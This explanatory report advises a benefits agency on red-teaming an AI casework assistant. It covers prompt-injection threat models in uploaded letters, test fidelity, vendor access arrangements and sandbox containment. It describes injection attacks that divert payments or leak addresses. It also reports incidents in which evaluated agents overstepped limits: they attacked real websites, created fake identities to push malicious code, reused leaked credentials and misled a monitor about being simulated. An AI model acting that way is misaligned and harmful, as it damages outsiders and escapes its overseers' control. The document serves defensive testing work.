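| Goal | The victim's address appears in an explanation | A draft puts the attacker's account number on the victim's record | A draft puts the adviser's account number on the client's record |
| Harm | The attacker finds someone who is hiding from them | The victim misses payments, and the agency may have to pay twice | The same, for many clients |

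The adviser is easy to overlook as an attacker. A claimant can openly ask to change their own bank account, so they gain nothing by hiding the instruction, but an adviser who slips it into a client's medical letter could steal the client's money. The claim at the start of this section covers only attacks by a claimant on somebody else's record. The agency must either widen that claim or list dishonest advisers among the threats it hasn't tested.

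Outsiders may not need to know much about the agency's set-up to attack its system. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, free software that places an agent in simulated workplaces with simulated tools. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed attacks using tasks from a simulated office, and the same attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings. The model tested dates from October 2024, so the attack success rates are out of date. Still, the agency shouldn't rely on keeping its instructions secret, and could give them to the testers.

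The attacker's goal should be something testers can observe. CAISI builds each test scenario from a legitimate task and an attacker's task, and counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. In the benefits agency's version, a caseworker asks the assistant to process a new medical letter, which contains a hidden instruction to change a stranger's bank account. The testers then check the account number in the draft, so they don't have to judge whether the assistant seemed misled.

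Testers also need a list of every route by which untrusted text reaches the assistant. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends mapping these routes, planting harmful material in them and then making ordinary requests that cause the application to read it. For the benefits assistant, the routes include uploads and, if staff have pasted in emails from claimants, old case notes. An instruction planted in those notes could go unnoticed until the assistant opened the record while working on somebody else's claim.

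Recording the harm separately keeps the agency from treating all successful attacks alike. CAISI compared tricking an agent into sending a harmless email with tricking it into sending out a large amount of a user's data, and argued that the data theft deserves attention even if it rarely succeeds. For the benefits agency, revealing the address of someone who has fled a violent partner might be worse than a hundred wrong account numbers that caseworkers could correct.

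The testers' effort should also resemble the attacker's. When the UK institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts built custom software to strengthen their attacks. OpenAI argues that a test limited to simpler prompting could have supported only a narrower claim. A fraud ring that submits documents to the benefits agency every week for a year can learn from many failures, so a test that stops after 20 uploads is too weak. A test that assumes the resources of a foreign intelligence service might be too strong for this claim, though it could be right for another.

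### Why the model alone is not enough

Testing the assistant's model without its tools and data would show only whether the model tends to follow instructions hidden in text. That is useful to know, but it could lead the agency to overestimate or underestimate the risk. A model that follows a hidden instruction in the test might do no damage in the finished assistant, because the permissions prevent it from opening the record. The agency could also miss a danger if the document reader strips out the formatting that shows where the claimant's letter begins, because the model might then follow an instruction it resisted when tested alone.

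AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an account of Singapore's pilot, observes that connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems adds points of failure. In one case from the pilot, according to IMDA, the testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot in English and Chinese. Protections that worked in English could fail in Chinese, and the document search that made the chatbot's answers more relevant also gave it more confidential material to leak. Testing only the model, and only in English, would probably have missed both problems.

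NIST has also tested whole applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST evaluated them through model testing, red teaming and field testing.

After the whole system has been tested against the attacks, tests of individual components help explain the results. IMDA suggests testing a component alone, or removing it and seeing what changes. An attack on the benefits assistant might fail only because the document reader couldn't make out the hidden text. The assistant would pass, but the same attack could succeed with a better document reader.

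### What the copy must reproduce

Testers use the threat model to decide which parts of the assistant must be real and which can be imitations. A part must be real, or work like the original, if it affects whether an attack succeeds.

| Part | What the copy must reproduce | What can stand in for the real thing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The complete text, including the agency's additions | Nothing |
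| Document reader | The same version, with the same handling of scans and hidden text | Invented letters and forms, in formats that claimants use |
| Record search | The same search method and number of results | Fictitious records |
| Tools | The same commands, limits and error messages | Imitation tools connected to a test database |
| Permissions | The same rights to read and draft | Test accounts with those rights |
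| Filters | The same versions and sensitivity settings | Nothing |
| Approval step | The same screen and a realistic workload | Caseworkers handling invented cases |

The approval step is the easiest part of the system to copy incorrectly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a report on a large public red-teaming competition, points out that an attack can carry out a harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. If the test screen lists every record that the assistant opened, caseworkers may spot an attack that they would miss at work, where they see only the draft and its explanation. If the test screen hides the old account number, which the real screen shows beside the new one, they may miss an attack that they would catch at work.

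#### Synthetic records

The fictitious records have to include the complications found in real ones, such as people with the same name, separated couples who once shared an address, and claimants who have changed banks for good reasons. In a database of 50 people with no such complications, the search would rarely return the wrong person. IMDA recommends involving subject experts and, where good test data is scarce, generating more from a small starting set. Caseworkers could write that starting set. Changing the names in real records is riskier, because an unusual combination of illness, employer and town may still identify someone.

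The agency also needs ordinary cases with no attack in them. An assistant that refused every document mentioning a bank account would do very well in payment fraud tests but would be useless for ordinary work. IMDA advises testing a small, representative set of legitimate requests alongside the harmful ones. It suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and more edge cases where the risk is higher. These are starting points for general application testing, and an agency worried about rare but serious attacks would need more prompts.

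#### Imitation tools

An imitation tool should fail whenever the real one would. If the real case system rejects an account number with the wrong number of digits but the imitation accepts anything, the test will count attacks as successful that could never have worked. If the imitation returns a neat error where the real system returns a page of technical detail, testers may miss information that would help an attacker. The imitation should also record what the assistant tried to do, including requests the imitation refused.

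#### Marker records

Marker records make leaks easier to detect. Testers invent a detail that appears nowhere else, such as an unusual street name, and put it in one fictitious claimant's record. If the street name turns up in an explanation written for somebody else, the assistant has leaked that record. To detect payment fraud, testers can reserve an account number for the attacker and search every draft for it.

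IMDA calls such planted text a canary phrase. It warns that canaries can alter an application's behaviour, so testers should use them sparingly. Canaries should also look plausible. A record full of random letters might stand out to the model, and the model might handle one labelled "confidential" more carefully than an ordinary record. IMDA does suggest marking a few records as confidential to see whether the application will quote them, but as a separate test of whether the label works.

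An exact search for the marker won't catch every leak. The assistant might write that a claimant "lives near the old harbour" without giving the street, so a person or another model has to read at least a sample of the drafts. The logs also need checking, because the assistant might open the marker record while working on an unrelated claim but not mention it in the draft. In that case, its search has already failed and only the last step prevented a leak.

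### Keeping a register of differences

Even a careful agency's copy will differ from the assistant that caseworkers eventually use. Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox as an experiment on a proxy for the deployed system, and argue that fidelity only has meaning relative to a particular claim. For a claim about drafts, a smaller database might matter a great deal, while a different typeface on the approval screen probably doesn't matter.

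The operator should therefore keep a register of every known difference, and the agency and vendor should both check it. A few entries for the benefits assistant could read as follows, with invented figures:

| Part | In deployment | In the copy | Likely effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 2 million real records | 5,000 fictitious ones | The search confuses people less often, so the test may understate leaks | Add near-duplicates |
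| Upload limit | Five documents a day | None | Testers can try more attacks than a claimant could | Record the number of attempts |
| Caseworkers | 60 cases a day | 20 cases a day, and they know it is a test | They may catch more attacks than they would at work | Don't treat their rejections as proof of security |
| Model | The developer may update it | One fixed version | None until the developer changes it | Require notice and retest |
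| Input filter | The vendor's current settings | Settings from the vendor's manual | Unknown | Obtain the current settings before testing |

The column for likely effects is the most important part because whoever fills it in has to state whether a difference makes the assistant look safer or weaker than it is, or admit that they don't know. An unexplained "minor" in that column would be useless to an official who later has to decide what to conclude from the result about the deployed system.

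The agency has to keep updating the register after launch, because the deployed assistant will change while the copy stays the same. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after significant changes, including a new model, new instructions or new connections to other systems. If the vendor replaces the input filter, for example, the agency should add the change to the register and rerun at least the attacks that the old filter stopped.

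Special hardware could make some entries easier to verify. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs models in a protected part of a computer. Outsiders can verify the service's published policy, which names the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its instructions. If both the copy and the deployed assistant ran this way, the agency could compare their versions without relying entirely on the vendor's word. It would still have to check the records, permissions and approval screen itself.

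### How a vendor can give access

The model is the most sensitive part of the copy because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are expensive to produce and valuable to thieves. Testers also need to keep their attacks secret, since an attack the vendor has seen in advance is a poor test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that the information one side wants to keep private can be what the other side needs. The arrangements below resolve that conflict in different ways.

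#### A remote interface

Testers can send documents and requests to the vendor's service over a network and study the responses. This is quick to set up, and the vendor keeps its weights and most of its design private. Testers see the outputs and perhaps the model's requests to use tools, but they may not see what the search retrieved or why a filter blocked something.

The disadvantage for the agency is that the vendor can read every attack. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that promises not to log or reuse test material still require trust, and that the material could accidentally end up in training data. A vendor might also block the documents it saw without fixing the underlying weakness. Unless the contract locks the version, the assistant may change during testing.

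#### A copy hosted by the vendor

The vendor could build a separate copy of the whole assistant on its own computers and give the testers access to it. The testers could then attack the tools and filters together, and the vendor could show them instructions and logs without handing over the weights. OpenAI, for example, gives evaluators access to records of its models' intermediate reasoning where they need them to check for deception and similar problems. The testing organisations METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5.

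The vendor still sees the attacks. It also controls the environment, so the operator has to check that the copy matches the product and that the logs are complete. Testers can't attack the weights directly, and the vendor may forbid attacks on its hosting. The copy will also lack the agency's own connections to the assistant unless someone reproduces them.

#### A model uploaded to the operator

Users of the Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed upload a model and attack it there. The operator gets a version that doesn't change, can repeat any test and doesn't have to show the vendor its attacks. If the upload includes the weights, testers can use them to calculate misleading inputs that would be hard to find by trial and error.

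The vendor takes most of the risk, since a leak from the operator could expose its most valuable asset. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a leading model's unprotected weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. The benefits assistant's vendor can't upload the weights because another company owns the model. The test also can't cover anything the vendor doesn't upload. If the vendor uploads the model without its input filter, for example, nobody can find out whether an attack gets past the filter.

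#### Hiding the model and the test from each other

In a double-blind evaluation, the tester never sees the weights and the vendor never sees the test. Trask and colleagues do this with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The process works roughly like this:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a commercial cloud. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
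2. If the tester needs to know how to connect to the model, the vendor supplies a mock version for writing the test code.
3. Both sides upload their material. They may hide parts of their code, but the hidden parts can call only approved functions that don't send data out.
4. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

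*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had tried this with one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested the model on unused prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean setting. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only a public model and public data.

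The pilot gave weaker guarantees than its name suggests. Trask and colleagues report that replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open components was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted a set-up it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every layer of the software to confirm its fingerprint, and a Google service verified the chip's signed report. The method depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against a user. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal, though less than if they had sent their prompts through an ordinary interface.

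The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing needed. Legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort, according to Trask and colleagues. The benefits agency has a harder problem, because its assistant constantly calls tools, whereas the pilots put fixed sets of prompts to a model. The tools, records and filters would have to go inside the enclave or communicate with it in ways that both sides had approved. Testers could run an automated attack that adapts to each failure if the vendor approved the code, but they couldn't improvise freely.

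The US government is interested but does not yet offer a service. In March, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will inform voluntary standards and best practices. Tinfoil (2026) describes an enclave design that would give auditors limited access to a model's internal workings while protecting the weights. Tinfoil supplies the platform for this design, so an agency should ask for independent evidence before relying on it.

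#### Choosing between them

| Access | What the tester sees | What the vendor risks | What the agency risks | Attacks that become impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Outputs and perhaps tool requests | Little, apart from heavy probing | The vendor sees the attacks and may change the product | Those that need the weights or direct access to hidden components |
| Vendor-hosted copy | Whatever the vendor opens, perhaps instructions and logs | Exposure of its design | The vendor sees the attacks and controls the evidence | Those that need the weights, and any the vendor forbids |
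| Upload to the operator | Everything uploaded, perhaps including weights | Theft of the model | An incomplete copy | Those on components left behind |
| Double-blind evaluation | Agreed results and the visible code | Flaws in the enclave or the approved code | The same flaws, and less evidence about why attacks worked | Improvised attacks and those that need unapproved connections |

None of these arrangements alone lets testers poison the training data, for which the vendor would have to open its training process as well.

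The threat model should guide the choice. A claimant doesn't have the model's weights, so the benefits agency needs the right records, tools and permissions more than it needs the weights. As a reasonable compromise, the operator could run everything except the model and call a fixed version of it through a remote interface. The contract would have to restrict what the vendor and the model's developer could do with the test material, and the sandbox would need one carefully guarded connection to the outside. An agency would have better reason to insist on the weights if it feared an attack by a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy of the model.

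### Production settings and reduced safeguards

The agency must also decide whether to test the assistant with all its protections switched on. A test of the production configuration (the settings the agency will use in service) checks the agency's claim, because it shows whether testers could make the assistant reveal a record or draft a false payment change despite those protections.

Testing a model with reduced safeguards serves a different purpose, such as finding out what the model would do if a filter failed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can assess capabilities and risks related to national security.

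The benefits agency could learn from testing with the input filter both on and off. Suppose that 2 out of 100 attacks succeed with the filter on. If 60 succeed with it off, the filter is stopping 58 attacks that nothing else would stop, and an attacker who finds a way round it has a better than even chance of success. If only 3 succeed with it off, the model and permissions stop the other 97 without the filter's help. The result with the filter on is the same in both cases, but in the first the agency should worry much more about the next change to the filter.

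The two results need separate labels in any report. A vendor shouldn't be blamed for 60 successful attacks as though the deployed assistant had allowed them. It also shouldn't present a test of a specially hardened version as evidence about the product it sells. If the vendor tightens a filter for the test and loosens it at launch because caseworkers complain about blocked letters, the test results no longer describe the system the agency is using.

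## Keeping the test contained

The operator should plan for the attacks to succeed. If an attacker hijacks the benefits assistant, only the sandbox prevents real damage. The operator also has secrets to protect from outsiders and from the sandbox's other users.

### What can get out, and what can cross between users

A hijacked agent's actions are the most obvious danger. If someone has connected the copy to the agency's real email server by mistake, a successful attack could send a message to a real claimant. The attack material can escape too. A letter that fools the copy would probably fool the deployed assistant, so the testers' collection would be useful to a fraud ring. Agency data may leak even though the records are fictitious, because the assistant's instructions can reveal how the agency checks claims. The vendor's secrets may also leak, including any access keys that the operator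 holds.

Outsiders try to get at this material. METR (2026), one of the organisations that test OpenAI's models, described two attacks on its own systems. In March, thieves took a key to publicly available models and used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR's own tests use so much computing that the extra use didn't stand out. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to the newest models probed METR's public-facing systems. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database should have held only data on public models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs. METR doesn't believe the attackers read them. The operator of a shared sandbox could likewise guard its vendors' secrets carefully and still expose one that someone had stored in the wrong place.

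Even on dedicated hardware, one user's material can reach the next if nobody clears it away. A vendor might find a rival's instructions in an old log. An attack letter left in the fictitious case records could hijack the next vendor's assistant and lower its score. Leftovers can also inflate a score. If two vendors use the same filtering service and it learns from what it blocks, the second assistant may stop letters that would have got through in ordinary use.

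### The layers of protection

Three sets of advice appeared within three months of each other in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices the company now asks outside testers to follow, after it found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence where it needed several. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the government's civilian cyber security agency) published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* in November. All three mainly concern powerful agents, often with their safeguards reduced, so a benefits agency can apply some of the advice less strictly.

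#### Separate machines

The assistant, its tools and the fictitious records should run on machines that hold nothing else of value. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, distinguishes three kinds of isolation in its sandboxing protocol:

- Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- Host isolation keeps the model from breaking into the computer that runs the sandbox.
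- Network isolation controls what the model can reach outside.

The benefits assistant has three tools and can't run code, so host isolation should be fairly easy. An agent that writes and runs its own programs needs a much stronger barrier. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect such agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up often. Anthropic therefore wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses before the real test. The model examines the configuration and then tries to get out, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. For the benefits assistant, a conventional security test of the machines would probably be enough.

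#### Outbound connections

The sandbox should block every outgoing connection that nobody has justified. The US agencies recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks all destinations not listed, and a monitored gateway for the permitted traffic. Anthropic's practices allow only one connection by default, to the model's own interface. That default would suit the benefits agency if it ran everything except the model in the sandbox.

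It is easy to forget the connections that software makes on its own, such as update checks and error reports to the vendor. Before each evaluation, somebody should try to reach the outside from within the sandbox, because the network may be open even if the plan shows it as closed.

#### Short-lived credentials

Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program use a service. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that the operator can revoke quickly, and METR shortened the life of its own credentials after the two attacks. Anthropic also wants testers to keep the model's access key outside the test environment. A gateway can add the key to each request, so a hijacked assistant has no key to leak.

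The assistant's test accounts should work only on the test database and expire when the agency's booking ends. Spending alerts are also useful. METR added them where it could, because a sudden bill may be the earliest sign of a stolen key.

#### Monitoring during the run

Anthropic asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. Reading the logs afterwards may reveal what went wrong but can't prevent it. The monitor needs to be given the scope of the exercise, and should alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond it. For its own tests, Anthropic built software that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect.

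This is difficult in a hacking test because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing firm Irregular's August account of its failures, explains that existing tools also flag most of the legitimate activity. The harmful episodes occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec says Irregular should have solved this before selling its services. The benefits agency has an easier job because its assistant has no reason to contact anything outside the sandbox except the model, so a single attempt to contact anything else is enough to stop the run.

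Operators should be careful with monitors that rely on a model's own account of its situation. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of incidents involving its models at Irregular, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning after the event missed the most serious case because the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A log of attempted connections records them whether or not the model believes its surroundings are real.

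#### A stop procedure

The operator needs a way to cut off the assistant's tools and network at once, and staff who have practised using it. Both the US and the Australian guidance call for rehearsals. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US practices also call for a shutdown policy that covers monitors that fail or are tampered with. In a shared sandbox, users should agree in advance on when a problem in one test stops everyone else's. To preserve evidence, the operator should isolate the affected machines and save their contents before rebuilding them.

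The US definition of an incident needs adapting for attack tests. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as an agent taking significant *uninstructed* actions that break the operator's limits. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. This usefully separates an agent's own misbehaviour from someone else's attack, but the benefits agency is mainly testing prompt injection. If its stop procedure copied the US definition, it might not cover a hijacked assistant that reached a real system. The procedure should apply to any action that crosses the boundary, whether or not someone instructed it.

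#### A reset between users

The safest way to reset a shared sandbox is to build each user's machines from a clean copy and delete them at the end. The US agencies recommend this kind of single-use infrastructure where possible. Erasing only the case records isn't enough, because the search index, the filter's memory and temporary copies of uploaded letters can all carry material into the next test. The operator should move the logs that the agency needs into storage that other users can't open.

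#### Checks on the task

Before the run, someone should confirm that the task can be completed within the rules. Anthropic warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which may take them outside the test's boundaries. In the benefits test, the caseworker's ordinary request should work from start to finish before anyone adds an attack.

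Fictional names, web addresses, phone numbers and account numbers must also not match anything real. Checking them once isn't enough. As Irregular points out, people register new web domains all the time, so a domain that was free when somebody wrote the test may belong to a company by the time the test runs.

Anthropic also wants prompts to state the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. This advice suits hacking tests better than tests of a finished product. If the benefits agency adds a line to the assistant's instructions, the product it tests will differ slightly from the one it deploys, so it should enforce the limit through the network and leave the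 instructions unchanged. The Australian guidance likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### The UK institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July 2026 test in which agents acted against outsiders. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges and asked the agents to solve a security challenge. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

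In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer of the project refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

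AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. Monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran might have caught the problem days earlier, but AISI had none.

AISI stresses that the agents used a connection the testers had given them, and that none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. Making the sandbox harder to break out of would therefore not have prevented the attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters against hacking attacked real targets.

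AISI says the agents persisted with a hard task and tried routes that nobody had intended. Faulty instructions in some runs implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound. It also says it hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

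AISI drew three lessons. Testers should have to justify internet access each time. They need monitoring that can flag or block an action during the run. They should also assume when designing evaluations that a capable model may exceed its remit, so they should limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made these changes. By 1 October it had made all three and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

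The incident also exposed a particular risk in shared testing, that different vendors' agents could affect each other through a public website even if their machines were completely separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Rebuilding the sandbox wouldn't remove what an agent had posted elsewhere. A later agent might then succeed only with an earlier one's help, which could spoil the comparison between vendors.

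### One faulty environment, several developers

At Irregular, the connection was a mistake. Its engineers had invented a company for a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data, and they didn't notice that the company's name matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the address of the simulated target, and in most runs the models kept to that address. In a handful of runs, they attacked the real site over the open connection.

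The problem affected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that four runs against the site extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The number of incidents is still in dispute. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario and argues that they are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic, however, described three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. In September it added a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. That incident also happened in an evaluation built by the same partner. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents one. Irregular gave no total and had earlier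 declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

An agency using a shared sandbox should therefore be able to find out whether a fault affected its own runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, proposes that evaluators record the configuration used for each run. If the benefits agency's operator discovered in March that a gateway had been open since January, it could use those records to identify every affected test. Without them, the agency might have to doubt all its results from those months.

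Anthropic initially saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It changed its view in September after finding that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is a strong argument for getting the simple precautions right.

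Irregular has promised a white paper on good practice that will cover internet access, among other things. It gave no publication date, and the paper doesn't appear to have come out as of early December 2026.

### Realism and isolation

The case for live internet access is that real attackers have it. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their value without it, because the test may understate what a model can do and lead a developer to release the model with too little protection. A convincing imitation of the internet is also hard to build, since an agent may search for anything.

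When a test is connected to the internet, an agent can affect websites whose operators never agreed to take part. A more realistic test also gives the agent more ways to harm them. Isolation has limits too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face had started in a highly isolated environment with no direct internet access. That is a reason to add monitoring and a stop procedure to isolation rather than leave the connection open.

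Anthropic's current position seems a reasonable compromise. Cyber evaluations have no internet access by default. When a test of an unreleased model may need access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

Most tests of government systems don't face this dilemma. The benefits assistant doesn't browse the web in service, so cutting it off makes the test no less realistic. The testers can research and write their letters on other computers and then bring them in. A system that does use outside information needs more thought, as these invented examples show:

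| Test | Connection needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits assistant reading claimants' letters | Only the model's interface, if the model runs elsewhere | The deployed assistant doesn't use the internet |
| Chatbot answering from an agency's website | None; a saved copy of the site will do | Testers can plant hidden instructions in the copy |
| Assistant that checks bank details with an outside company | The company's test service | An imitation may return different errors |
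| Research agent that searches the open web | Saved pages for the attacks, then a short supervised run on a few permitted sites | Live results change, and the agent must cope with them |
| Test of how well a model can hack | None by default; tools copied in beforehand | The agent is looking for targets and may find real ones |

The case for a live internet connection is strongest for the research agent, but testers still shouldn't plant attacks on public pages, where someone else's agent could read them. They can run the attacks on saved pages and use the live connection only to check that the agent's ordinary searches work.

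### The European Commission's inquiry

The incidents may also have legal consequences for the developers. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

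The companies may be able to argue that the EU AI Act doesn't cover the tests. Some lawyers maintain that it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official quoted in the article agreed that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but said they take effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

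The official interprets the exemption as covering a developer only while its test stays contained. It is less clear how that would apply to a test like AISI's, where the agents had internet access from the start and could reach real people without leaving the test environment.

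## Running the simulated attacks

A test campaign should start with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones. The benefits agency first runs its assistant on ordinary cases, then tries known attacks. Next, software searches for new attacks aimed at this particular assistant, and skilled people look for whatever the software missed. Once the vendor has fixed the weaknesses, the agency repeats the tests.

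| Stage | What goes in | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary cases | Mistakes and refusals that no attacker caused | All attacks | Caseworkers' time to write the cases |
| Known attacks | A fixed list | Weaknesses that are already public | Attacks designed for this assistant | Keeping the list up to date |
| Automated search | An attacking model, a goal and a budget of attempts | New attacks in large numbers | Approaches that the scoring doesn't reward | Computing, for both the attacker and the assistant |
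| Human red teaming | Skilled people with time to experiment | Unexpected routes, including ones that depend on knowing the work | Whatever they don't get round to | Wages or prizes, and judging the results |
| Repeat after fixes | The changed assistant, the old tests and some new attacks | Fixes that don't hold, or that break ordinary work | Attacks invented later | Much of the earlier cost again |

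### A baseline without attacks

Testers begin by giving the assistant a few hundred invented claims that contain no attacks and recording how many it handles correctly. Without this baseline, they might mistake an ordinary error for a successful attack. For example, an assistant that sometimes confuses two people with the same name can put the wrong account number in a draft even when no one has tried to trick it.

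The baseline also shows how much a defence interferes with ordinary work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI used for its hijacking tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary tasks with no defence, but only 39% with PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. An agency that installed such a filter would be safer partly because its assistant completed fewer tasks.

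Testers should keep measuring how well the system does its ordinary work during the later stages, because an attack can do damage without reaching its goal. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 75% to 52.6% when the material contained an attack. In the benefits agency, a comparable attack would be a letter that fails to divert a payment but leaves the claim half processed.

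### Known attacks

In the second stage, testers put each attack from a fixed list into a document the assistant will read, then search the drafts for the attacker's reserved account number. This is quick, and the agency can use the same list on every vendor's product and every later version.

The benefits agency's list should include letters that try to give the assistant orders and letters that try to make it record a false fact, such as the wrong date for the start of an illness. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports tests of injections that corrupt compliance documents written by language models. Attacks that tried to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while attacks that tried to falsify the content succeeded every time.

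The language used in the tests also matters. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. One part, led by Singapore, tested two agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testing bodies took most of the tasks from public collections, including AgentDojo, and translated them from English, while Kenya wrote ten new ones.

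Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, and others hid a harmful instruction in a file. A third group made innocent requests that were easy to mishandle, such as sending information to a person who shares a name with another contact. An agent failed if it ignored a hidden instruction but also refused the legitimate task. The benefits agency could sensibly copy that rule, since a claimant still needs an answer if the assistant rejects their letter.

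The institutes wanted to improve testing methods more than to rank models, so they called the agents Model A and Model B. This was their third joint exercise, and the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined all three exercises and found no later one.

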